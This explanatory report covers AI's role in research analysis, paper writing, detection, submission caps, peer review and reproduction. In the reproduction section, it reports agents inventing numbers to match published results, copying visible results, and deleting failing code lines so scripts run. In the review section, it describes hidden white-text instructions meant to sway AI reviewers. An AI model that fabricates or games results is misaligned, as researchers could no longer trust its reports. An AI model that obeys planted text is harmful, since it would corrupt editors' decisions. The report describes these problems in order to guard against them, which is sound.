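Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan in advance, usually before collecting the data. It works less well if the data are already available and an analysis takes an hour, because nobody can tell whether the team ran the analysis before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet, so that the researchers cannot test it on that model beforehand. This makes it harder to tune a prompt to one model's quirks. The protection is partial, since results from current models will often hint at the next model's results.

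The immigration team is in a better position because it controls access to its own data. Before anyone opens the answers from the second wave, an agent can write the full analysis script and test it on invented data with the same columns. The team checks the script, registers it and the verdict rule, and runs the script once on the real answers, so the agent cannot adjust the main analysis to the results.

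A detailed plan also makes agents' estimates vary less. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result.

When the team can't settle a choice in advance, it can run the agent many times and report all the results. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers, and Gao and Xiao's comparison of Sonnet and Opus supports this. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), Jessica Hullman notes that anyone can now ask Claude Code to repeat a paper's analysis and add variations. Running all the reasonable versions of an analysis is called a multiverse analysis, and until recently the work involved deterred many researchers.

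The results need to be sorted by what they measure before anyone summarises them. Averaging all of Gao and Xiao's volume estimates, for example, would give growth of about 2% a year, which describes neither dollar volume nor share volume. A hundred runs are also not a hundred independent estimates, because agents based on the same model share its tendencies.

A separate checking agent helps remove invalid work. Bertran's auditor read the full log of each run, compared the reported numbers with the computed ones and rejected a third of all runs. Removing these runs narrowed the gap between the results from sceptical and confirmation-seeking prompts but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, so it may have missed errors that it would also make.

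AI reviewers are less useful for choosing between valid methods. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, two AI reviewers commented on each report. Many agents then changed their measures, but their estimates stayed as far apart as before. When the agents instead saw the five highest-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together on some questions. This was largely because they copied the reports, so the agreement is weak evidence of which method is right. On trading volume, where the top reports disagreed, 78 of the 90 agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

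These experiments did not test human review, because the agents worked alone. Review matters most where agents write whole papers unattended. Reading every line of code would use up much of the time the agent saved, so the team should concentrate on the choices that changed results in the experiments. The team can compare the number of residents left after each cleaning step with the number it expected, read the lines that build the hostility measure, and check which towns are in the comparison group and how the script calculates standard errors.

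Drawing the conclusion is the easiest part of the analysis for the team to take back from the agent. One team member can apply the registered rule to the estimates before reading the agent's conclusion. If the two conclusions differ, the team should check the log to find out why.

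## Writing, disclosing and submitting papers

The immigration team now has a result, and a model could turn its notes, tables and scripts into a complete manuscript in minutes, as it could for thousands of other teams. Journals and preprint servers have responded by restricting what authors may use a model to write and asking them to disclose its use. Since October 2026, some have also limited how many papers one person may submit.

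### More manuscripts, with denser prose

The most detailed evidence comes from the management journal *Organization Science*, which set up a task force to study AI's effect on the journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. The earlier period includes the first year after ChatGPT's release, so the rise since its release may be larger.

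The task force scored each abstract with Pangram, a program trained to tell AI-written text from human text. In a check of about 230 full manuscripts, a high score for the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout. The table shows what happened to manuscripts submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
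| Below 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

Another 46 manuscripts in the last row had gone to reviewers but had neither outcome yet. If they do as well as the others that reached reviewers, the share invited to revise will be just under 5%, still less than half the share in the first row.

The editors probably didn't know which papers AI had written, so prejudice against AI is an unlikely explanation. But the table doesn't show that AI makes a given paper worse. When the task force compared manuscripts by the same author, heavy AI use no longer had a detectable effect on decisions, while poor readability still did. Perhaps too few authors had submitted manuscripts both with and without heavy AI use for a modest effect to show up. Or the authors who rely most on AI may write papers that editors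 would have rejected anyway. The task force suspects that some people turn to AI as a last resort for a weak manuscript and that others accept its text with little scrutiny.

The writing became harder to read. On the Flesch scale, which gives lower scores to text with long words and long sentences, the average abstract scored 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. AI-written abstracts contained more jargon and more nouns built from verbs, such as "operationalization", but fewer passive sentences and fewer hedges. Removing a hedge can change a claim. If the team writes that a centre "may have hardened attitudes in some towns" and the model changes this to "hardened attitudes", the paper reports a different finding. Anyone who lets a model edit a results section should compare the hedges before and after.

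The number of abstracts with little or no AI writing fell after ChatGPT's release, and all the growth came from the other three groups. This doesn't prove that AI caused the growth, since a paper moves from one group to another when its author has a model polish the abstract. Better evidence comes from business schools. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by their articles in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. The task force identified 48 schools that then published more in those journals and matched them with 48 that had started from a similar level but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the first group sent *Organization Science* about 0.1 more papers per school per month than the second, or slightly more than one a year. Almost all the extra papers had AI scores above 15%. The difference shrinks to 0.07 without schools in mainland China and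 Hong Kong, and the task force calls its measure of incentives noisy. Still, the result suggests that AI leads to additional papers where careers depend on publication counts.

Authors who adopted AI also posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN than those who did not, according to a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues that Gartenberg and colleagues cite. The data end in June 2024. As in Anthropic's survey, the early adopters may already have been more productive before they used AI.

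The finance scholars Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov used Claude Opus 4.1 to write 380 papers in about 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. They first searched company accounts for signals that predict which shares will beat the market. They started with more than 30,000 candidates, compared them with 200 patterns already in the literature and kept 95 that were new. Claude received a report of the statistical results for each signal and wrote four papers, each with a different theory to explain the same pattern. Penn State calls the papers nearly indistinguishable from human work but reports no blind test.

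A reader who saw only one of the four papers would think that the researchers had started from a theory and then tested it. Presenting a theory devised after the results as if it came first is called HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. All four theories fit the same numbers, so the numbers are not evidence for one theory over another. If the immigration team found that hostility fell near the centres, a model could just as easily write an explanation based on friendly contact with newcomers as one based on the jobs that a centre brings. The team's registered plan lets readers see which explanation it proposed beforehand. Velikov says that current AI agents write much better papers than the 2025 pipeline did, so the quality of the prose will be even less help in spotting HARKing.

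### What authors may use a model for

Outlets can set different rules for the same task. The table compares the Economic History Review's policy (2026), issued in September, with *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?* (2026), updated in August.

| Task | Economic History Review | SSRN |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Allowed | Allowed without disclosure |
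| Making the author's own text clearer | Allowed if the words and argument remain the author's | Allowed, with disclosure if the model substantially changes sentences or organisation |
| Translating the manuscript | Not on the list of permitted uses, so authors should ask the editors first | Allowed, with disclosure if the use is material |
| Drafting text from notes | Forbidden | Authors must check and disclose it, and the contribution must remain theirs |
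| Cleaning and analysing data | Allowed, subject to the usual standards of accuracy, replicability and transparency | Authors must disclose any material use |

The *Economic History Review* bases its AI rule on the view that authors, by submitting an article, assert that they have read the literature, analysed the data and drawn their own conclusions. The journal lets authors prompt a model to clarify an existing paragraph, but not to restructure the argument or supply new evidence.

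Still, the journal is strictest about prose and more lenient about data work, where a model can do more damage to a finding. Using a model to rewrite an introduction does not change the estimates, but in the experiments with agents, unnoticed decisions about data cleaning changed the results. The rule makes more sense in history, where the argument is often a large part of the contribution, than it would for the immigration team's survey paper.

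In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers around the world, 74% were unclear about what AI use to disclose (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). The publisher has since updated its guidelines for books and journals, which now ask authors to be open about any significant use. Authors still have to decide what counts as "significant", or as "material", the word SSRN uses. Work on a global reporting standard continues.

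### What a useful disclosure contains

SSRN offers a template in which authors name the tool, give their reason for using it, and state that they checked the output and take full responsibility. It takes a minute to fill in. However, "to improve readability" and "to analyse the data" fit the same blank, and a reader needs far more detail in the second case. A useful statement shows which findings depend on a model and how someone else could check them. The immigration team's statement might read:

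> GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, accessed through the API on 3–5 March 2026) labelled 20,000 survey answers as hostile or not hostile. Two authors labelled a random sample of 500 answers without seeing the model's labels, and we used this sample to correct all estimates. Claude Code (Opus 4.7) wrote the first version of the cleaning and regression scripts. One author checked the lines that build the hostility measure and select the comparison towns. We wrote the text ourselves, and GPT-5.4 then corrected the English in the introduction. We did not use AI to interpret the field notes. The online archive contains all prompts, labels, scripts and logs, including those of discarded runs. We take full responsibility for the article.

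The statement separates the tasks because each needs its own check. It also names a task in which AI played no part, which matters to anyone who objects to AI in interpretive work. The details are much easier to record during the work than to reconstruct a year later, when a reviewer asks for them. Only 36% of the researchers in the Oxford survey kept such records.

A disclosure can also be informal. Avasthi (2026) begins a blog post about arXiv with three sentences explaining that Claude organised a list of grievances into a draft, which Avasthi then argued with and revised. From this, readers learn where the ideas came from and who decided on the final text.

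Authors also have a reason not to disclose AI use. In the Oxford survey, 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others see their work, and one respondent tried to "make sure my AI use is undetectable". The fear is plausible, given how much the word "AI" alone mattered in the experiment by Chakravorti and colleagues. If reviewers mark down papers that disclose AI use, honest authors are at a disadvantage. A journal could reduce this by requiring the same form from everyone, including authors who used no AI, and by showing it to reviewers only after they have judged the paper. Reviewers would still need the details of any AI used in the analysis from the start to assess the method.

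### Why a model cannot be an author

SSRN does not accept AI tools as authors because authorship carries responsibilities that only people can fulfil. If someone finds an error in the immigration paper, an author has to answer questions, correct the article and perhaps retract it. An author who invented data can lose their job. A model can draft a reply to a critic, but it cannot face consequences for an error, and its owner may have retired it by the time the error is found.

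Authorship can mean taking responsibility for a paper or, under the *Economic History Review*'s definition, having done the work. A researcher who lets a model draft a whole article, then checks every claim and stands behind it, could be its author under the first definition but is closer to its editor under the second. SSRN mostly follows the first, but it also says that AI should support and not replace the author's contribution, so it would probably not welcome such an article either.

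Both ideas require authors who have agreed to put their names on the paper. *“AI Slop” Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names* (Asaf, 2026) describes an investigation into a group of little-known journals that published AI-written papers under the names of professors who had not written them. Nobody takes responsibility for these papers, although they appear to have real authors. Readers can't rely on a familiar name alone, and should check whether the paper is on the professor's own list of publications.

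### Detecting AI-written text

Journals can run submissions through detection software, and the best programs now make few errors. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the economists Jabarian and Imas, in which the detector Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human-written texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI-written ones, depending on the model. These rates alone don't show how many authors would be wrongly accused, because that also depends on how many people submit honest papers.

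If a journal receives 1,400 human-written submissions in a year, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag about 14 of them, and one with a 0.1% rate will flag one or two. If the journal also receives 100 AI-written papers and the 1% detector catches 97, it will have 111 flagged papers, about one in eight of them written by humans. If there are only 20 AI-written papers, roughly four in ten of the papers flagged by the same detector will be human-written. The risk also grows over a career. If errors are independent, someone who writes 20 papers without AI has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once at the 1% rate, and a 2% chance at the 0.1% rate.

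An average rate can also hide differences between groups. In the example, suppose a quarter of the 1,400 human authors write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 3.4% of them and 0.2% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 1%, but 12 of the 14 wrongly flagged authors come from that quarter. An editor who plans to act on a detector's score should ask how the program performs on authors like those who submit to the journal.

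Gartenberg and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting only trends across thousands of texts. Editors at the *Economic History Review* judge individual manuscripts, using detection software from the publisher, Wiley, along with reviewers' reports and their own judgement. They can reject a paper if they suspect forbidden use. They can also send a formal letter of censure, bar the author from the society's events or end the author's membership. Suspicion seems too weak a standard for these heavier penalties, and an accused author should at least have the chance to show dated drafts and notes.

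The detector also measures something different from what the journal's rule forbids. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline sections of their own report, find better phrasing and write code, then revised the text extensively by hand. Pangram scored the report 8.8% and classified it as fully human. An author who let a model develop an argument in this way would break the *Economic History Review*'s rule but probably pass the detector. A higher score might go to an author who wrote every sentence and then asked a model to clarify the English, which the rule permits.

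Detectors cannot identify AI use in background research, programming or analysis. If a researcher steered an agent towards a favourable result and then wrote up the run by hand, the text would contain no trace of AI. A reviewer would have a much better chance of finding the problem with archived prompts, scripts and logs.

### Bans on careless and numerous submissions

arXiv has chosen a standard of evidence that few innocent authors will meet. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission proves that they didn't check a model's output. 404 Media lists the kinds of evidence that count, including invented references, a model's leftover offer to make changes, and a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers. After the year is over, the author can post new papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed outlet has accepted them first. The Next Web describes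 this as a one-strike rule, though a section chair must confirm each ban and authors can appeal. The threshold, according to arXiv's scientific director in CERN Courier (2026), is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation".

This rule almost eliminates false accusations over style, but it catches only careless people, because anyone who deletes leftover AI comments and checks the references will pass. arXiv also needs to check references carefully before banning anyone, since a real article with a garbled title can look invented. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes a critic who doubts that arXiv's staff can apply the rule to so many papers, and who points out that arXiv exists to share papers quickly and freely, not to check their quality.

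SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, paused submissions about AI for 90 days while volunteers worked on a policy. It exempted papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and considered empirical studies of AI in society case by case. The pause was meant to let moderators quickly reject a flood of low-quality papers. But a paper's topic is a poor indicator of how its author wrote it. The pause would have stopped a careful test of language models for annotation but allowed a machine-written essay on housing policy.

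By 26 August 2026, an SSRN author page in the name of an established professor listed 258 working papers from that year. According to *1个月写104篇论文，这位终身教授的产出速度吓到同行*, a Chinese news report (李 and 安, 2026), 104 of them were from August alone, about four a day. Many ran to dozens of pages. *The incredible shrinking SSRN page*, a blog post, records the list shrinking from 259 papers to 99, then 44, then 1, before the page disappeared. SSRN said that uploads had surged and that it had removed 257 papers and frozen the account, according to *이게 가능해?*, a Korean newspaper report (김, 2026).

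Some observers had wondered whether the papers were a joke or an impersonation, which a frequent co-author denied. According to 李 and 安, the co-author said that the named researchers had produced and uploaded the papers, using AI to varying degrees and often starting from old notes, derivations, code or drafts. The co-author conceded that some papers might contain errors and that the researchers had not disclosed AI use consistently, though they should have where it was heavy. The professor had not commented by the end of September. None of this shows how good the papers were, and colleagues could not have read even good papers at the speed they were uploaded.

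The economist Michael Makowsky offered an explanation in the same debate but stressed that it was a guess. A researcher who quickly turns many half-formed ideas into papers can claim them before anyone has done the hard work of testing them. If the practice spread, a doctoral student who spent two years on one of those ideas might hear from a reviewer that it already exists in a preprint.

### Limits on the number of submissions

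arXiv introduced a general limit on 1 October 2026. Each submitter may now send two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that moderators used to restrain only the few people who posted far more than anyone could reasonably write, and that AI has made that ceiling hard to define. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. It followed a rule from January that new authors need an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had been enough before.

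Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the limit, 4% more than in September. Submissions would probably have risen without the limit too, since doubling in two years means growth of about 3% a month. But the limit applies only to the person who submits, not to every author, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A group of ten could post 240 papers a year without breaking the rule.

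The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) closed this gap when it introduced its own cap on 4 November. *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) limits each person to three submissions as author or co-author in any twelve months, including research notes and correspondence. If one member of a team has reached the limit, the journal will not consider the team's paper, although each person may request permission for a fourth submission once per calendar year. The editors reported that submissions had grown by 19% from 2025 to 2026 and that one scholar had sent six manuscripts in four months. They called the growth an existential threat to journals.

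A cap on submissions per author helps more if a few people are behind the growth than if many are. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers there and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Journals may be different. *Organization Science* received 6,957 submissions from 11,887 authors in five years. Even with three authors per paper, that averages fewer than two submissions per person. Some will have sent many more, but most of the extra papers probably came from people who would never exceed a limit of three a year. The journal coped by raising its number of deputy editors from six to eleven and doubling its senior editors to about 60, but some deputy editors still handled more than 250 manuscripts a year.

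### Who bears the cost

The cap of three submissions a year would clearly hurt large teams, because a laboratory director may be a co-author of every paper. The AJPS editors reply that they know of no recent case in which one person published more than three articles there in twelve months, and that even major laboratories are unlikely to write more than three suitable papers a year. The publication record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cap limits submissions and journals reject most of what they receive. If the journal accepted one in ten of a director's papers, six submissions a year would produce 0.6 articles on average and three would produce 0.3. The cap would then halve the director's output in the journal, even if no one had ever published more than three articles there in a year. The editors' better argument is that authors will choose which papers to submit. If the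 director can tell which three are strongest, the loss will be much smaller, and reviewers will see fewer weak papers.

Avasthi objects to the reasoning behind arXiv's limit, arguing that the pace of published science should not depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. A scientist with AI tools and automated laboratory equipment can now get from one question to the next in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which discourages people from submitting anything a moderator might find unusual. Dietterich defends the limit as fair to other authors, whose good papers can wait days or weeks while moderators clear the queue. Both have a point, but Avasthi's argument applies better to a preprint server than to a journal, because readers can ignore a preprint, while a journal has to find reviewers for every paper it doesn't reject immediately.

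Non-native speakers have the most to gain from AI help with their English, but early evidence on whether they benefit is discouraging. *Organization Science* rejected papers without review about 32 percentage points more often when the whole team was based outside the main English-speaking countries, after the task force adjusted for readability and AI use. Heavy AI writing did not narrow that gap, though among papers that reached reviewers, AI use did no additional harm to these teams. An author's institution is a rough guide to their first language, and the gap may come from topic, theory or methods, which better English would not fix. Still, the gap is a reason to keep the *Economic History Review*'s exception for improving clarity, and to be careful about punishing authors whose English a detector flags.

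Newcomers without contacts will also find arXiv's endorsement rule harder to meet than an email address requirement, especially if they work outside a well-connected university. The AJPS cap affects them through their co-authors. A doctoral student who writes a paper with a prolific supervisor may have to wait months for the supervisor's limit to reset, or use the supervisor's only waiver of the year. Leaving the supervisor's name off would let the student submit at once, but it would misstate who is responsible for the paper. Journals with such caps could exempt a doctoral student's first paper from the supervisor's limit.

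## Reviewing manuscripts and reproducing published results

The immigration team has submitted its paper, and the editor has to find two or three experts who will review it without pay. If the journal publishes it, other researchers can download the data and scripts and check the numbers. Models can do part of both the reviewing and the checking. In October 2026, two Harvard researchers reported that a model wrote better reviews than well-paid experts. A few days later, an anonymous critic's AI audit of 138 papers linked to two prominent economists became public.

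### A test against well-paid reviewers

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to give human reviewers every advantage. They used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on drafts before they submit them to a journal. The service pays outside experts well, hides the authors' names from them and asks for at least a page and a half of constructive advice. In a follow-up survey, 65 of 74 authors rated their review's quality as high or very high. The comparison covers all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 reviews, since ten papers had two reviewers.

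Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the anonymised paper and the instructions given to human reviewers, but no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for reviewing and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington chose GPT-5.5, from a different developer, as the judge. It saw each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

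The AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, the judge's choice depended on the order of the reviews. King and Worthington also had the judge compare the reviews in seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, and the AI review won 87% to 100% of pairs. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the result barely changed when the judge could also read the manuscript.

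An AI judge may favour AI prose, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their lead. The researchers also showed ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews to three former editors of leading journals, who preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The editors didn't know that a model had written one review in each pair (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). With only ten pairs, even if the AI review was better in all of them, the true share of pairs in which it is better could be as low as 74%. The editors also hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a review seemed useful but not whether it was right.

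A separate check of the matched reviews found that about 5% of the AI's claims about the manuscripts were wrong (57 of 1,039), compared with 16% of the human reviewers' claims (152 of 956). The AI reviews cited no invented sources. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, and claims that nobody could verify stayed in the total. Vague advice, such as a suggestion to say more about mechanisms, therefore lowers a reviewer's error rate, but it would have to be far more common in the AI reviews to explain the threefold gap.

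*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) summarises other weaknesses that critics found. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, a model had drawn up the areas of comparison, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' topics. The shortage of qualitative papers matters most here, because the result probably applies to the survey researcher's manuscript but provides little evidence of how well a model would review the ethnographer's.

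King and Worthington did not measure whether AI reviews improved authors' papers. A review with twenty correct suggestions can still make a paper worse if the authors respond by adding twenty robustness checks that bury the argument. They also did not study editors' decisions or what happens when a whole field uses the same reviewer. They disclosed that they created and run rapidPeer, though the finding that AI outperforms its reviewers is unfavorable to the service.

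Turner says peer review has two purposes, to help authors improve a paper and to help editors decide what to publish. The Harvard evidence concerns the first purpose, and authors can act on it without waiting for a journal. The psychologist Paul Bloom gave Claude a paper that a journal was already considering. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had asked it before submitting.

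### Why other comparisons disagree

Two comparisons from medical journals, published in 2026, had opposite results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews came from models.

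The model's age explains part of the disagreement. King and Worthington used a recent model at its highest reasoning setting, and they had expected it to do better only in some areas, based on research on earlier models. The measure also matters, because someone asked which of two reviews is better may choose the clearer, better-organised one even if the other makes more distinct points. Comparing single reviews also can't show how much each additional reviewer contributes. Three people will usually notice different things, whereas three runs of one model are likely to repeat the same points, as they did in literature screening.

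The prompt and the person using it probably explain the more negative findings from *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues scored 10,389 of the journal's reviews for signs of AI writing and calculated the shares of words related to theory, contribution, clarity, data and empirical methods. Reviews with heavy AI use were harder to read and narrower, with more emphasis on theory and less on data. Word counts are a crude measure of what a review covers, but a reviewer who says little about the data is of limited use to the immigration team, whose main risk is in data cleaning.

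The AI-assisted reviews that Gartenberg and colleagues studied came from people who let a model do some or most of the writing, with whatever prompt they happened to use. These reviewers may also have been the busiest or the least interested. The study therefore describes how AI reviewing works in practice, while King and Worthington describe what a capable model does with careful instructions. Nearly 40% of *Organization Science* reviews now contain some AI-generated text, according to the newsletter Scalene.

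Scientists at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) had experts judge each point in a set of human and AI reviews, mostly of natural science and health papers. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the website of the tool they built, reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is a strong result because the best of several reviewers is a demanding benchmark, but it is far from King and Worthington's near-total win. The site also compares three public AI reviewers on 78 papers.

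| AI reviewer | Points per paper | Share of points that hold up | Points per paper that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 7.9 |

The CMU team was testing its own product, but the trade-off it found is plausible and resembles the one in screening. OpenAIReview produces more than twice as many sound points as CMU's tool, along with about eight bad ones. An author revising a draft can ignore the bad points, but has to answer each one if an editor forwards them with a decision letter.

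AI reviewers can also be manipulated, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) presents this as the main concern about using them. A model receives its instructions and the manuscript as one stream of text, so an author can hide a request for a favourable review in white type. An editor can catch this by converting the file to plain text and reading it.

Authors who write for the reviewer's known preferences are harder to guard against. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official AI review prompt. Authors would use it to revise their paper, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining where they disagree. Some would presumably keep rewording the paper until the review was favorable, much as a researcher can adjust an annotation prompt until it fits the test sample. King and Worthington therefore also propose a second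 AI review using a prompt that the journal keeps private, with human reviewers for hard cases and an editor who makes the decision. A private prompt will help less if the same model writes both reviews.

### When every reviewer consults the same model

Journals ask for several reviews because one reviewer's mistakes should partly cancel out another's. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a discussion paper in *Management Science*, models what happens to this benefit when all the reviewers see the same AI assessment.

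In the model, each paper has a true quality and each reviewer estimates it with some error. A reviewer who has read the AI assessment reports a weighted average of the AI's estimate, with weight w, and their own, with weight 1 − w. Suppose the AI's errors are as large as one person's, with a variance of 1. The average of three such reports has an error variance of w² + (1 − w)²/3. Dividing 1 by that variance gives the number of independent reviewers who would be equally accurate.

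| Weight on the AI assessment | Correlation between two reviewers' errors | Three reviewers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 independent reviewers |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

If all three reviewers give the AI a quarter of the weight, it acts as a fourth reviewer. If they mostly defer to it, the editor receives three letters that contain less information than two independent ones, and the letters' agreement makes the verdict look well supported. A more accurate AI would deserve more weight, so the numbers would be better with an AI reviewer as good as the one in King and Worthington's test.

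The model assumes that the AI's errors are equally likely to favour or harm a paper. A bias in one direction would be worse, because adding reviewers who rely on the same AI doesn't reduce it. If the AI tends to undervalue ethnography, for example, that bias affects all of those reviewers.

The same problem can extend across journals. Suppose reviewers misjudge a good paper 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, three journals in a row will reject it about 6% of the time. If all three journals rely on one model that makes the same mistake each time, the figure approaches 40%. This would hurt researchers with unusual papers most, because they depend on being able to try another journal.

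*Fighting Fire with Fire* still recommends bringing AI into the review process, because reviewers already use it privately and journals can't see how or with what prompts. The paper calls this "shadow AI". Another concern is capacity. In the paper's model, a journal's waiting time is inversely proportional to its spare capacity, so a journal that goes from 80% to 95% of its capacity will take four times as long to respond.

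Under one proposal, a journal would run its own AI review of every submission, limited to tasks it has tested, such as checking methods or clarity. Authors would then respond or withdraw their submission. Human reviewers would receive the manuscript, the AI review and the response, and concentrate on matters such as the paper's contribution. The journal would keep records so it could estimate how strongly the AI influences its reviewers.

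Reviewers would stay more independent if they submitted a short verdict before the journal showed them the AI review, and added to their verdict afterward. They would save less time, since they would have to check the basics themselves, but the journal would still get the separate judgments it wanted from several readers.

### Confidentiality and what journals permit

A manuscript under review is confidential and may contain unpublished ideas or details about research participants. A reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot passes it to a company that may keep it. Several journals and publishers restrict reviewers' use of AI because of this risk, and because of doubts about accuracy and about who is responsible for mistakes. Reviewers should therefore check the journal's policy and, if it is unclear, ask the editor before uploading anything. A general question, such as how many towns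 a study needs for reliable standard errors, reveals nothing about the paper and is much less of a problem.

Detection software can't enforce such rules well, because the writer of a flagged review may have used a model only to correct the English. Journals can use AI more safely through contracts or local models. Gartenberg and colleagues had an agreement under which Pangram deleted all the journal's texts after scoring them and didn't train on them. Erz credits King and Worthington with similar precautions. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) tests another option, running an open-weight model on the journal's own computer so that no manuscript is sent to an outside company.

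### Grant proposals and research assessment

Funders and universities could also use models to judge research, but there is less evidence on how well this works. When researchers gave three models 12 grant proposals, the models' scores fell between 3.2 and 3.8 on a four-point scale, while human reviewers averaged 2.5. If nearly all scores fall within half a point of one another, small random differences between runs could decide which proposals are funded. High scores alone would do no harm, because a funder only needs to know which proposals are best.

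Economists have also asked models to rate more than a thousand anonymised papers, and papers from more prestigious journals received higher ratings. The ratings may reflect quality, or just the style, topics and methods that prestigious journals prefer. Assessment panels read papers partly to find good work in obscure places, and a model that has learned the usual journal hierarchy would help little with that.

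### Reproducing results with and without the code

Reproduction means getting a paper's results again from the same data, and some forms test more than others. Someone could rerun the immigration team's scripts, write new scripts from the description in the paper, or replace some analysis choices with other reasonable ones to see whether the finding holds.

Rerunning the scripts often takes work because file paths break, software packages change and instructions omit a step. An agent reads the instructions, lists the files, installs the right software versions, runs the scripts in order and repairs what fails. It then compares each number in the output with the published tables and reports the differences. The person in charge has to check the repairs, because an agent can make a script run by deleting the line that caused the error.

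*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tests agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 reproduction tasks from 54 papers. The agents can do much of this work, but they sometimes invented numbers under pressure to confirm a published result, so ideally an agent should not see the published numbers until it has produced its own.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, applied this separation to a harder task, in which agents had to rebuild the analysis without the original code. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them. So one model extracted a description of the methods and empty versions of the tables from each paper, and an agent received only these and the data. The agent wrote a script for each table and filled in the numbers. Software then compared every cell with the original, and another agent traced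 each discrepancy to its cause.

One study tested AI agents on 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had already found fully reproducible. The three best agents got the sign of the coefficients right more than 85% of the time, and more than 70% of their estimates fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. The best combination was GPT-5.4 with OpenCode, a free agent program. The same model did worse with other agent programs. OpenCode let it use much more text per task, which took more time and money.

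The confidence interval is a lenient standard for reproduction, because the same data and method should give almost exactly the same estimate. If a paper reports an effect of 5 points with a standard error of 2, an agent that finds 1.5 still counts as successful, although 1.5 would not be statistically significant.

Most errors came from methods sections that left out or contradicted something in the code, and fewer came from agents misreading the instructions. The original code averaged more than 5,000 lines per paper, too many for a methods section to describe completely. Before it submits, the immigration team can give an agent only the methods section and the data. If the agent gets a different number, the team probably left a decision out of the methods section.

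Because all 48 papers were reproducible, each failure was a false alarm about a sound result. Such false alarms would be a problem for a journal that used these agents to find errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 published coefficients are wrong, and an agent flags all 100 plus 30% of the 900 correct ones. Only about one in four of the 370 flagged coefficients would be wrong. An agent's failure to reproduce a result is a reason to check the code, but calling the result an error at that point would usually be a mistake.

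### The audit of Saez and Zucman

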